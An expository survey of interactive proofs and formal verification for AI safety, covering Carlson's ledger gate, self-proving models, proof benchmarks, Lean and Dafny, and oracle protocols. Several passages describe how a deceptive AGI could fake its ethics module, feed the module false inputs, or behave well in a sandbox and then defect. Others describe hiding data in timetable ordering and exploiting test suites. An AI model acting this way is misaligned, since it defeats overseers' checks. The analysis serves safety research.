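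A branching program is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an output of 0 or 1. It is read-once if no path asks the same question twice. Two programs can ask their questions in different orders and still always give the same output, so comparing their diagrams doesn't settle whether they are equivalent. Testing them on sample answers can easily miss a small difference. With 40 questions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations of answers, and a forged program might differ from the original on only one. A million random trials would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

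The test instead turns each flowchart into a polynomial. The answer to a question is represented by a variable *x*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each "yes" arrow contributes a factor *x*, and each "no" arrow a factor 1 − *x*. Multiplying the factors along each path that ends in output 1, then adding these products, gives the polynomial. It equals the program's output when every answer is 0 or 1, but the verifier can also evaluate it at other numbers.

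Suppose the reference program lets a robot move only if the way is clear (*x* = 1) and a person has approved (*y* = 1). Its polynomial is *xy*. A forged copy also lets the robot move when neither condition holds, so its polynomial is *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier works modulo 7 and picks *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 at random. The reference gives 15, which is 1 modulo 7. The forged copy gives 15 + 8 = 23, which is 2, so the verifier rejects it. The forged copy would pass only if *x* or *y* were 1, as in 13 of the 49 possible pairs.

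If two read-once programs ever give different outputs, they agree at a random point with probability at most *m*/*q*, where *m* is the number of questions and arithmetic is modulo a prime *q*. Carlson requires *q* to be at least 3*m*, so the error is at most 1/3. Twenty independent rounds reduce this bound to about one in 3.5 billion. With 40 questions and a prime near 2⁶¹, one round reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a small difference that random trials would almost certainly miss shows up at nearly every point.

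In Carlson's version, the verifier picks the random numbers, the prover evaluates both polynomials, and the verifier compares the results. The procedure doesn't check the prover's arithmetic, so an untrusted prover could report the same value for both. The prover may also be the party that forged the copy.

The verifier can do the evaluation itself. It gives the starting point the value 1, multiplies by *x* or 1 − *x* along each arrow, and adds up the values that arrive at each question. This takes one pass through each flowchart, which is little more work than reading it. Carlson calls the procedure a BPP test, and her appendix describes BPP as what a single efficient machine can decide with random choices and a small chance of error. A weak agent that holds both programs can therefore run a reliable test without the prover, but the test is no longer an interactive proof.

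The restriction to read-once programs is serious. If a path contained the same question twice, *x*² could appear where another program has *x*. The two are equal at 0 and 1 but not elsewhere, so the test could reject a correct copy. Carlson notes that deciding whether two programs are equivalent is intractable in general. A robot's program repeats a question if it checks for people both before and during a movement, and a large neural network is not a flowchart of this kind. For an exact copy, comparing the files bit by bit is simpler. The polynomial test is useful when someone has rearranged a program and claims that its outputs have not changed, but it cannot detect a flaw that the reference copy shares.

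### Small proof error, poor coverage

Carlson compares testing random behaviours with Michael Rabin's random test for prime numbers. If a number is composite, at least three quarters of the random choices in Rabin's test will reveal that it is, so the chance that fifty choices all miss it is at most 4⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Carlson expects researchers to develop a similar "menu of witnesses" for safety. But Rabin could prove that most choices reveal a composite number, and no comparable theorem shows that an unsafe agent misbehaves in any fixed share of situations.

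Suppose one behaviour in a million is unsafe and the verifier tests 1,000 at random with a checker that never makes a mistake. The chance that it finds no unsafe behaviour is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999,

or about 99.9%. Reducing the error of each proof to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ doesn't help, because the verifier almost certainly never looks at an unsafe behaviour. It would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding one, and about 69 million to reduce the chance of missing them all to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the agent then performed a million actions a day of the same kinds, about one a day would be unsafe.

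Even these figures hold only if the verifier's sample resembles the situations in which the agent will act. A strong agent with something to hide could limit its misbehavior to conditions that the verifier is unlikely to sample. Carlson suggests sampling more heavily in areas of concern or, as a sounder approach, questioning several provers that cannot communicate with each other. Targeted sampling helps if the verifier knows where the danger lies, but a weaker verifier often will not know.

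Carlson's patent application confuses the chance that a proof is wrong with the rate at which the agent fails. It describes running a test with a 50–50 chance of error on 100 different, randomly chosen instances of a problem, and concludes that the chance of error is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure is right for 100 independent tests of one false claim. But if the instances are 100 different behaviours and only one is unsafe, the other 99 tests don't check it, and it passes with probability 1/2. The application also makes a less important mistake, equating 2⁻¹⁰⁰ with one failure in 100 years for a machine that acts once a second. As a failure rate, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would mean one failure in about 4 × 10²² years.

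In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson explains that an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ means about one false positive in 2¹⁰⁰ tests, so people can rely on the test if the number of possible behaviours is far smaller than that. This is correct if the verifier tests every behaviour. However, she counts possible behaviours as the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so even a device with two outputs and 100 possible inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. She also suggests, following Rabin, that a safe AGI with a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would be insurable. But an insurer would need to know how often the AGI causes harm, which the proof's error does not measure.

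A verifier can avoid the coverage problem by checking one claim about all behaviours at once. The polynomial test for forgeries does this, since it covers all 1.1 trillion combinations of answers. Sum-check can do the same for the claim that no timetable exists. It could also do so for safety if someone had a formula that equalled 1 for every unsafe behaviour and 0 for every other. Even then, the honest prover might have to do an impossible amount of work. Carlson describes a related protocol for counting solutions to logical formulas, but she does not apply it to behaviour in any of her worked methods.

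Another option is to check each output when it appears. Carlson includes such program-checking methods and points out that they keep working while an AGI rewrites its own code. The verifier doesn't have to consider behaviours that never occur, but it needs a quick test for each output and a way to hold back the action until the test is complete. The scheduling agent can check a finished timetable this way, but not a plan whose harm would appear only months later.

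### The ledger and the sandbox gate

The reference copies must be stored where a powerful AGI cannot tamper with them. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, had already proposed storing them on a distributed ledger, or blockchain, a record that many parties hold copies of and extend only by agreement. Every AGI of a given class would have the same ethics, visible to all and protected from secret changes. A newer generation would also have to license key components from the older one. Smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that carry out an agreement automatically, would enforce the license terms. Carlson compares this to the checkpoints in cell division, which block the next stage until the cell has passed certain tests.

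The 2021 proposal turns the ledger into a gate between a sandbox, which is a closed environment for simulations, and the outside world:

1. Developers create an ethics module in the sandbox and store an encrypted reference copy on the ledger.
2. Every AGI of the same class receives its own copy. Changing the reference or an individual copy requires a strong consensus.
3. An AGI that seeks release, or access to restricted technology, presents its identity credentials.
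4. A smart contract compares the AGI's copy with the reference. If they match, it records the result, issues a certificate and opens the gate.

The credentials identify the AGI and the comparison shows that a file has not changed, but neither shows that the file controls the AGI. A deceptive system could present a perfect copy of the module while another program chose its actions. It could also run the genuine module and feed it false information, for example by describing the theft of enrolment lists as a routine backup. The module would then approve the theft, even though it had correctly judged the information it received. To link the file to the running system, the verifier would need evidence from the machine itself, recorded by a party other than the AGI. It would also need to know that no action could bypass the module.

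In 2019, Carlson anticipated a related objection, that an AGI might fake benign goals in the sandbox and pursue its real ones after release. She answered that its control system must be transparent and have its values at the root, so that people can see the values directing its behaviour. This would work if the behaviour tree really did choose every action, but that is what the verifier is trying to find out. As a further safeguard, she proposed that many AGIs, perhaps 500 in a generation, must agree before anyone could unlock the technology for the next generation.

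The ledger must also store a set of ethics. Carlson defines moral behaviour as voluntary, non-fraudulent exchange, and wants to prevent one party from forcing its values on another. In 2021 she claimed that encouraging and enforcing such exchanges solves every problem of value alignment "in principle". The definition is hard to apply between unequal agents, because a much stronger agent may know how to get a weaker one to agree to almost anything. Carlson had conceded in 2019 that her definition might not solve the problem of an AGI that understood human psychology well enough to manipulate people. A smart contract can confirm that both parties signed, but there is no obvious way for it to verify that both understood the deal.

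### Concessions and later work

Carlson acknowledges many of the reasons these tools fall short of proving safety. She writes that people cannot yet, in general, state ethical axioms precisely, and that the field has no exact definition of safety. She therefore calls her argument that safety could pass from one generation to the next only a "weak proof". Even if people never define safety, her tests could make unethical behaviour less likely, though they would not prove that an AGI is safe. She concludes that the methods are "necessary but not sufficient to ensure human safety".

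Carlson argues more convincingly that interactive proofs are not sufficient than that they are necessary. She shows that they suit a weak verifier and an untrusted prover, but not that every other approach must fail. Her forgery test works better without a prover, and people might also limit what a strong agent can do without proving anything about its values.

In the published reviews of *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, two anonymous reviewers recommended changes to the structure and presentation, but neither examined whether the safeguards would hold against a deceptive AGI. Carlson applied to patent the ledger in January 2020 (*System to Ensure Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, 2021) and the interactive proofs in June 2022. The second application adds a case in which a human gives a zero-knowledge proof to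 an AGI verifier. It otherwise repeats the four conditions as steps of a method and still leaves it to others to find a suitable representation of safety.

Five years after Carlson's paper, Chen and colleagues described their work as initiating the study of single-prover interactive proofs for AI safety. Carlson had already proposed such proofs, but her examples adapt existing tests. Chen and colleagues address what a verifier can establish when a claim depends on human judgement, a question on which Carlson proves no new theorem.

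Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building AGIs that provably meet requirements set by people, so that nobody has to question a finished AGI about its safety. They expect AI to help with the formal proofs and with finding out how trained networks compute their answers. They argue that no other path can guarantee control. Carlson had criticised Omohundro's earlier proposals for not showing how to put formal methods into practice.

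Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, presents a more practical version in which a neural network writes ordinary code and a proof that the code meets its specification. People then run the code instead of the network. He reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year, and that the proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. This approach also narrows the gap at Carlson's gate, because the proof covers the code that people run.

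## AI provers before a fixed checker

In Tegmark's scheme, an AI system sends its proofs to a short program that people can read in full. The scheduling agent could also use such a program as its verifier. A strong agent cannot persuade or confuse the program, which only carries out a fixed set of checks, so the scheduling agent's lack of skill matters much less. The difficulty is then in producing the proof, since an AI system that has found the right answer may still be unable to prove it in the form the checker requires.

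### Self-proving models

If a language model gets 90% of algebra questions right on a test, a student who asks it one question still cannot tell whether the answer is among the wrong 10%. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a fixed verifier that it is correct.

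The verifier *V* is an ordinary algorithm for one task. A person proves that *V* is sound by analysing its instructions. Soundness means that for every input *x* and every prover, *V* accepts a wrong answer *y* with probability at most *s*. This guarantee depends only on *V*, so a badly trained prover cannot weaken it.

Completeness is harder to preserve. The classical definition only requires that a perfectly honest prover succeed, and a trained model will sometimes depart from what that prover would do. One wrong coefficient in a sum-check polynomial is enough for a rejection. Amit and colleagues therefore ask only that the model succeed on most inputs of the kind it will meet in practice. If μ is the distribution of those inputs, the model's verifiability is

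Pr[*V* accepts *y* after questioning the model],

where *x* comes from μ and *y* is the model's answer to *x*. Suppose the verifiability is 95% and *s* is 1%. Accepted wrong answers can make up at most one percentage point of the 95%, so the model must be right at least 94% of the time.

If the university merges with another and its exam lists no longer resemble those in μ, the model may fail to prove most of its answers, but the chance that *V* accepts any given wrong answer is still at most *s*. After a rejection, the scheduling agent can ask the model to try again, although *k* attempts can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer to as much as *k* × *s*.

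Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In one, transcript learning, the trainer runs an honest prover against *V* on many inputs, records the conversations that *V* accepts, and trains the model to predict the prover's messages. This requires an honest prover that can run in practice, which doubly efficient proofs provide. Without one, the trainer can sometimes start from a solution and build the input from it. For example, factoring *p* − 1 for a large prime *p* is hard, but a trainer can multiply some small primes, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime, which gives both *p* and the factors of *p* − 1. A model trained on such inputs may learn patterns specific to how they were generated and fail on inputs from elsewhere.

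They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of transcripts needed grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so messages twice as long may need four times as many transcripts. One assumption is that the training objective has a simple, single-peaked shape. This does not hold for large neural networks, so the result is only a rough guide.

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no honest prover. The model answers a question, the trainer simulates *V*'s side of the conversation, and the model's own replies lead to acceptance or rejection. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the accepted conversations more likely. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, and let *A* be 1 if *V* accepts and 0 if it rejects. Amit and colleagues show that

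∇ver(θ) = E[*A* × Σ ∇ log *p*(token)],

where ver(θ) is the verifiability, ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, *p*(token) is the probability the model gave to a piece of text it wrote, and the sum covers all such pieces. Averaged over many conversations, the adjustments therefore increase verifiability. But a model that never succeeds has *A* = 0 every time and learns nothing, so training has to begin with a model that already proves some of its answers.

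The experiment used a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and also checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so *s* = 0.

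| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, for more than a third of the inputs, the model gave a correct answer but could not prove it. Verifier feedback helped but took four million rounds of training, against 100,000 for transcript learning. The best model was also trained on the first few steps of the calculation that leads to each proof. It could prove some answers that required longer calculations than those shown in training, so it did more than copy these steps.

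This is a toy task, and a few lines of ordinary code find both the divisor and the proof. The method also requires a separate model for each task. Training on automatic checks has nevertheless spread far beyond such tasks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls it the dominant way to refine language models after their initial training. Many of the checks are test suites, which have no soundness guarantee, so a model that learns to pass them may learn to exploit what they miss.

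### How well current agents follow a proof protocol

Most agents have not been trained for the particular verifier they will face. Shu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose agents could read the description of a protocol and carry it out. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases from 15 problems. In 36 cases, the agent sends a single certificate. In 40, it must answer over several rounds, using protocols that include sum-check and the test for telling two graphs apart. In the remaining 24, it must produce a proof for existing proof-checking software. The agent may write and run code, but it has ten minutes and one attempt.

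GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the ten models. Over three runs, it passed an average of 62.0 cases, including 21.0 of the 40 cases with several rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, averaged 41.3 cases, including 9.3 of those 40. Kimi K3, which had a single run, passed 22 cases, including 3 of the 40.

All of the claims were true, so the benchmark measures only how often agents get true claims accepted. The protocols' mathematics limits cheating. In the cases with several rounds, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻²³ (about one in eight million).

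Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In the run that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol failed 16 of the 40 multi-round cases and Terra failed 31, but Sol had found the right method in 8 of its failures and Terra in 7. Sol made mistakes in following the protocol or managing tools and time in 7 of its failures, and Terra did so in 18. When the experimenters advised Terra to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, its passes rose from 9 to 14. An explanation of how each case was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised them to 22.

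If a strong agent sends a correct message in the wrong order, a fixed checker rejects it, and the scheduling agent sees the same rejection as for a false claim. One remedy is to give the prover a copy of the verifier for practice. This would not weaken soundness as long as the real run uses new random numbers, because soundness already allows for provers that know the verifier's code.

Sol's 62% does not estimate how often it can prove true claims in general, because of how Shu and colleagues selected the cases. They gave Sol each candidate case with a reference solution and a hidden property that made the case easier, and kept the case only if Sol could then complete the proof in ten minutes. This removed cases that Sol could not handle even with help, including any that another model might have managed. They also dropped cases that all of a series of weaker models solved, which lowers the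 scores.

The prover in these tests is a model together with the programs it writes. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 when it could run code and 2 when it could not.

### What an interactive certificate costs

Developers can prevent protocol mistakes in ordinary software by building the protocol into it. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) does this for a model checker, a program that checks whether a system has some property in every state it can reach. An engineer might use one to check whether a lift can always return to the ground floor, whatever buttons people press.

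The prover first solves the problem and sends the verifier a list of the operations it performed, with claims about their results. The verifier checks these claims without repeating the operations. As in the timetable example, it treats logical formulas as polynomials and questions the prover about their values at random points. The verifier's work depends on the number of operations in the list, whereas the prover's depends on how long each one takes, and a single operation may involve an enormous number of states.

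Czerner and colleagues measured running times on 53 standard problems that their program could solve within 15 minutes. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. Its chance of accepting a false result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in four million. But on a few problems with long lists of small operations, the verifier took almost as long as the prover.

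The prover does most of the computation. Solving a problem and answering the verifier's questions took twice as long, on average, as solving alone. The solver was also 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no proof. These figures suggest that a certified answer takes very roughly twelve times as much computation as an uncertified one. A strong agent with a large server may accept this if a weak agent could not otherwise use the answer.

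Czerner and colleagues save memory by going through the operations in reverse order, but this is unsafe against a clever prover because the prover learns a random number before it sends the polynomial that the number will test. They show that the method is sound if the prover forgets each question after answering it, and consider this assumption reasonable for software that may be faulty but isn't malicious. A strong agent with a memory could cheat in the same way as a sum-check prover that knows the verifier's next number. Most of the reported memory savings, which average a factor of 16, depend on the reverse order, so a scheduling agent that distrusts the prover would have to do without them.

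### Proofs in Lean and Dafny

Lean and Dafny are programming languages with software that checks proofs. The prover sends a complete proof and the software checks all of it, so it needs no random questions. For a verified program, someone first writes a specification of what the program must do. An AI system can then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification.

The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. The program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far, so for the list 5, 3, 7 it stores 5, then 5, then 7. To help Dafny verify it, the prover adds an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that after *i* numbers, the stored value is the largest of the first *i*. Dafny then checks that the invariant holds at the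 start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. The proof covers lists of every length.

Dafny passes these checks to an automatic solver, so its users have to trust the solver and the software that translates the program for it. In Lean, the prover builds the proof through a series of commands, and a small core program checks every step of the resulting proof, so users have to trust less software. Users of either language don't have to trust the proof's author.

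But the user must make sure that the prover has proved the right thing. Dafny has an "assume" statement that makes it accept a claim without proof, and Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs. A prover could also weaken the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes an audit that can reject submitted code even if the verifier accepts it. The scheduling agent could similarly keep its own copy of the specification and reject any submission that changes it or adds assumptions.

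Success rates now vary more with the choice of tasks than with the language. In the 2025 figures, language models did about three times as well in Dafny as in Lean. Shu and colleagues tested Sol and Terra on AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, where Sol produced accepted Dafny programs for 84.4% of the tasks and Terra for 74.0%. On an enlarged set of their own cases, chosen to be difficult, Sol averaged 11.3 out of 16 in Lean and 7.7 in Dafny. In all these tests, the agents had a general study guide that an AI agent had written.

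AI systems also use Lean for mathematics. Shu and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which released a manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and also published a formal version in Lean. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they express the theorem in the manuscript, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

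In *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) counts AI systems that write Lean proofs as an example of models learning to prove their outputs to a fixed verifier. These systems have the same one-sided guarantee. If the checker works correctly, no prover can get a false theorem accepted, but a model may fail to prove a true one.

### Is provable compliance the only safe route?

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only provable compliance can guarantee control over AGI is persuasive because the alternatives are weak. Testing covers only the situations someone tried. Training makes bad behaviour less likely but rules nothing out, and people's judgement becomes less reliable as systems surpass them. A sound proof checker, by contrast, is equally reliable however intelligent the prover is.

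*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that AI is writing code faster than people can review it, and describes machine checking as one of the few safeguards that can keep up.

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 may seem to make the plan impossible. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program ever outputs a timetable with a clash. For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that runs *Q* with its output suppressed and then outputs a clashing timetable. The new program outputs a clash exactly when *Q* finishes, so the procedure could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had proved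 that impossible in 1936.

However, a builder does not need a procedure that judges every program correctly. The strong agent can write the program and its proof together, and the scheduling agent can refuse any program that comes without an accepted proof. The scheduling agent will turn away some good programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from rejecting all the bad ones.

The builder can also arrange the system so that the proof is easy. Suppose a short filter examines every timetable and blocks any in which a student has two exams at once. To prove that the system never releases a timetable with a clash, someone only has to prove that the filter works and that no timetable can get around it. The program that generates the timetables could be a neural network that nobody understands.

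Without a filter, the obstacle to proving properties of a neural network is mostly the number of possible inputs. A network that accepts at most 1,000 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply, and in principle someone could test them all. But there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them, so a practical proof needs some regularity in the network that covers many inputs at once, and training is not guaranteed to produce one.

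The specification gap is a more serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, because a proof guarantees only what someone has written down. The filter would accept a timetable in which a student has five exams in one day. The university could add a daily limit and then discover that some students have no time to travel between buildings. Each new rule closes a gap that somebody has noticed, but a stronger agent searching for timetables that satisfy the rules may find others.

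Simple prohibitions are easier to specify than good outcomes, but they have gaps too. A program without network access cannot send the enrolment lists to an outside address. It could still hide information in the timetable the university publishes. Ten exams in the same slot can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone can carry 21 bits. A few published timetables would be enough to reveal which exams a particular student is taking.

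A weak agent that can't write a good specification can still find some of these gaps by testing a proposed specification on answers it knows are wrong. For example, 0 is a wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7, but it would pass the faulty specification that required only a non-negative result. This method works only for mistakes the agent can recognise, so it is least useful where the capability gap is largest.

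Tegmark and Omohundro are largely right that, to be certain a system meets a requirement in every situation, people need a proof about the system or about a filter that checks everything it does. But for this to make provable compliance the only *safe* route, the requirements must capture safety, and nobody has yet written requirements that do. In the meantime, people can reduce risks they have not specified. For example, a registrar who reads the timetable before it goes out may notice a student with five exams on one day, even though no rule forbids it.

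## Claims that rest on human judgement or outside facts

The registrar can read one timetable before it goes out, but some claims depend on more judgements than any person has time to make. Suppose the university asks the strong agent to draft a long contract with an exam software supplier. Whether the contract is sound depends on how a lawyer would judge each passage, and the university wants to use as little of the lawyer's time as possible. Chen and colleagues start from a similar contract in *How to Avoid Debate*. Their other example is an output that depends on a large public dataset, such as the web, where a verifier wants to check the output with only a few lookups.

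In both cases, the strong agent claims that a known procedure gives a certain result when run on the lawyer's answers or the web's contents. The lawyer and the web are oracles, which both agents can query but not inspect.

### Why sum-check fails with an oracle

In sum-check, the verifier must evaluate a polynomial at a random point such as *x* = 5, *y* = 7. It could do this for the exam timetable because it had a formula, but nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgement.

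Suppose two bits *x* and *y* number four passages of the contract, and the lawyer's verdict *O*(*x*, *y*) on each is 1 for "sound" or 0 for "unsound". The simplest polynomial that matches all four verdicts has this value at the point (5, 7):

24 × *O*(0,0) − 30 × *O*(1,0) − 28 × *O*(0,1) + 35 × *O*(1,1).

The verifier can't ask the lawyer about passage (5, 7), because there is no such passage. It could compute the value from the formula, but only with all four verdicts. With 10,000 passages it would need nearly all of the verdicts, so the protocol would save the lawyer no time.

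A result about proofs relativizes if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation in question can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A relativizing proof stays complete and sound under those conditions. The short certificates of NP relativize, since the verifier can run its usual quick check and query the oracle along the way. Shamir's theorem does not, because its proof relies on turning the whole computation into polynomials.

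Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is a good rule of thumb when human judgement decides whether an answer is right. It is too strong as a general claim, because a proof in Lean or a certified timetable can make a system safer without involving an oracle.

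### A limit on every protocol

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no efficient protocol can work for every procedure that uses an oracle. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which each answer is an independent coin toss that nobody can predict without asking. They showed that for some procedures that ask the oracle *t* questions, the verifier must ask it a number proportional to *t*. Interaction doesn't help, and neither does giving the verifier far more computing time or assuming that cheats can't break cryptography. Theorists had known since 1994 that Shamir's theorem fails for such an oracle.

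Their hard case is a procedure that reports parity, here whether the lawyer would approve an odd or an even number of the 10,000 passages. Changing any single answer changes the output. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 1,000 passages, a cheating prover can pick one passage at random and act exactly as an honest prover would if the lawyer's answer on that passage were the opposite. The verifier can notice only if it asks about that passage, which happens at most 10% of the time. If honest provers always succeed, the cheating prover succeeds at least 90% of the time. To reduce the chance of error to 1%, the verifier would have to ask at least 9,900 questions.

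Barbara and colleagues also proved a lower limit on message length. If the prover claims there is a long solution the oracle would approve, its messages can't be much shorter than that solution, even if the verifier may ask many more questions than it needs to check one solution.

The same cheat works whenever the verifier can't infer one answer from the others, even if the answers are far from random, as a lawyer's are. A useful protocol therefore needs an extra assumption or, as in debate, a second prover. Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and study two assumptions, one about the procedure and one about the oracle.

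### Procedures that tolerate wrong answers

A procedure that asks ℓ questions is ε-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same when someone changes at most εℓ of the answers. If ε is 1% and ℓ is 10,000, the output must stay the same whichever 100 answers are changed, even if a cheat chooses them.

The definition has to cover follow-up questions, because one wrong answer can change which questions come later. For example, if the lawyer says that a passage limits the supplier's liability, the procedure might call for three more questions about the limit. Chen and colleagues don't count the later answers as wrong if they are right for the questions that are then asked. But the output must still be robust to everything that follows from the early mistake, which is harder to achieve when the questions form long chains.

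Even a voting rule can fail the definition. Suppose the university will sign if the lawyer would approve at least 9,500 of the 10,000 passages. If the lawyer would approve exactly 9,500, changing one approval to a rejection reverses the decision. The university can solve this by requiring the strong agent to claim at least 9,600 approvals, but concluding only that there are at least 9,500. If the true number is below 9,500, at least 101 of the claimed approvals must be false.

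### Spot checks on 10,000 judgements

With that margin, the verdict tolerates 1% wrong answers. The strong agent sends a list of all 10,000 questions with the answers it says the lawyer would give. The verifier confirms that these are the right questions and that the listed answers lead to the claimed verdict. It then picks 459 entries at random and asks the lawyer about them. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the chance that all 459 entries are right is less than

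0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099,

or just under 1%. This holds however capable the strong agent is, provided it sends the list before it learns which entries the verifier will pick. The lawyer answers fewer than 5% of the questions. A review with a million judgements would also need only 459 checks if it tolerated 1% wrong answers, because the number depends on the share of errors and not on the length of the list.

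This check can often reject an honest prover that makes a few mistakes. In the formal model, the prover can query the oracle as often as it likes, so it knows every answer. A real strong agent would have to predict the lawyer's answers, since asking all 10,000 questions would defeat the purpose. If it gets 10 of them wrong, the verdict is still right, but 459 random checks will find at least one of the 10 more than a third of the time, and the verifier will reject. The verifier could instead check 1,000 entries and allow up to three mistakes. It would then reject this prover less than 2% of the time and accept a list with more than 1% wrong answers about 1% of the time.

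### What the full protocol adds

Spot checks save the lawyer's time, but the verifier still has to read the whole list and run the procedure on it. This is trivial for 10,000 yes-or-no answers, so the university would gain little from a more elaborate method. If a claim depends on billions of web lookups, a weak verifier may not be able to read them all and run the procedure. Chen and colleagues designed their protocols to remove this work too.

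Their fastest protocol for robust procedures uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the procedure, stores every question and answer in a Merkle tree, and sends the tree's short fingerprint.
2. It gives a short argument that the list behind the fingerprint contains the questions the procedure would ask and leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
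4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

With ε at 1%, a verifier that checks 200 entries has at most a 1/*e*² chance, or about 13.5%, of failing to detect that more than 1% of the list is wrong. Checking 459 entries lowers this below 1%. The fingerprint fixes the list before the verifier chooses which entries to check, as sending the whole list did, but the guarantee now depends on the prover being unable to break the cryptography.

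Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against any prover. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long text. The verifier can therefore reliably reject only texts that differ in many places from every text for which the claim is true.

Suppose every question comes directly from the contract, with no follow-ups. The text is then the list of questions with the lawyer's true answers. If the true verdict is "don't sign" and the prover claims "sign", robustness guarantees that the true list differs in more than 1% of its entries from every list that leads to "sign". A verifier that could read the true list would therefore almost certainly reject the claim. The verifier doesn't have this list, so it asks the prover for the few entries it needs, checks the answers with the lawyer, and uses a doubly efficient proof to confirm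 that the procedure asks those questions. It then knows that the entries are true. The prover gains nothing by preparing a false list, because the contract and the lawyer's opinions fixed the true one before the conversation began.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Follow-up questions make this harder, because the verifier can't confirm that a follow-up question is the right one without knowing the answers that led to it. Another proof of proximity, that the follow-up questions result from the first-round answers, would show only that they result from *some* list of answers close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants to see.

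To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum of each round's list. A checksum here is a set of numbers computed from the list so that no two lists close to the true one have the same numbers. For example, take the four answers 1, 0, 1, 1, and let the checksum consist of their total and the total after multiplying each answer by its position. This gives 3 and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing one answer gives one of four other lists:

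| List | Total | Total weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

All five checksums differ, so once the prover has sent one, it can defend at most one of these lists. To cover lists with up to 100 changes, the checksum needs 200 numbers. A powerful prover can still find other lists with the same checksum, but they differ too much from the true list to pass the proof of proximity. So unlike the fingerprint, the checksum doesn't depend on any limit to the prover's abilities.

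The verifier then works backwards. It first checks that the answers from both rounds lead to the verdict and match the checksums, and this check determines which entries it reads. It then checks that any follow-up questions among those entries result from a first-round list with the right checksum. Finally, it checks that the first-round questions it has read come from the contract. At every stage, it asks the lawyer to confirm the answers it reads. A procedure with five rounds of questions needs five proofs of proximity, which must share the total error tolerance.

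In the versions that are sound against any prover, the number of questions to the oracle grows with 1/ε and with the number of rounds of questions. Part of the verifier's own work grows with ε × ℓ × *D*, where *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps in the procedure. For the contract, with a chain of 50 steps, this is 0.01 × 10,000 × 50 = 5,000, before several factors that the formula leaves out. Running the procedure directly on the 10,000 listed answers would probably take less work. The verifier can reduce this part of its work by acting as if the procedure tolerated fewer errors, but it then has to ask the lawyer more questions.

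The cryptographic version needs only a fixed number of messages, and the verifier's work grows with 1/ε and the length of the contract, but barely with the number of questions the procedure asks. This makes it much better suited to large computations. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested any of these protocols in practice, so it is unclear how large a computation must be before the protocols save work.

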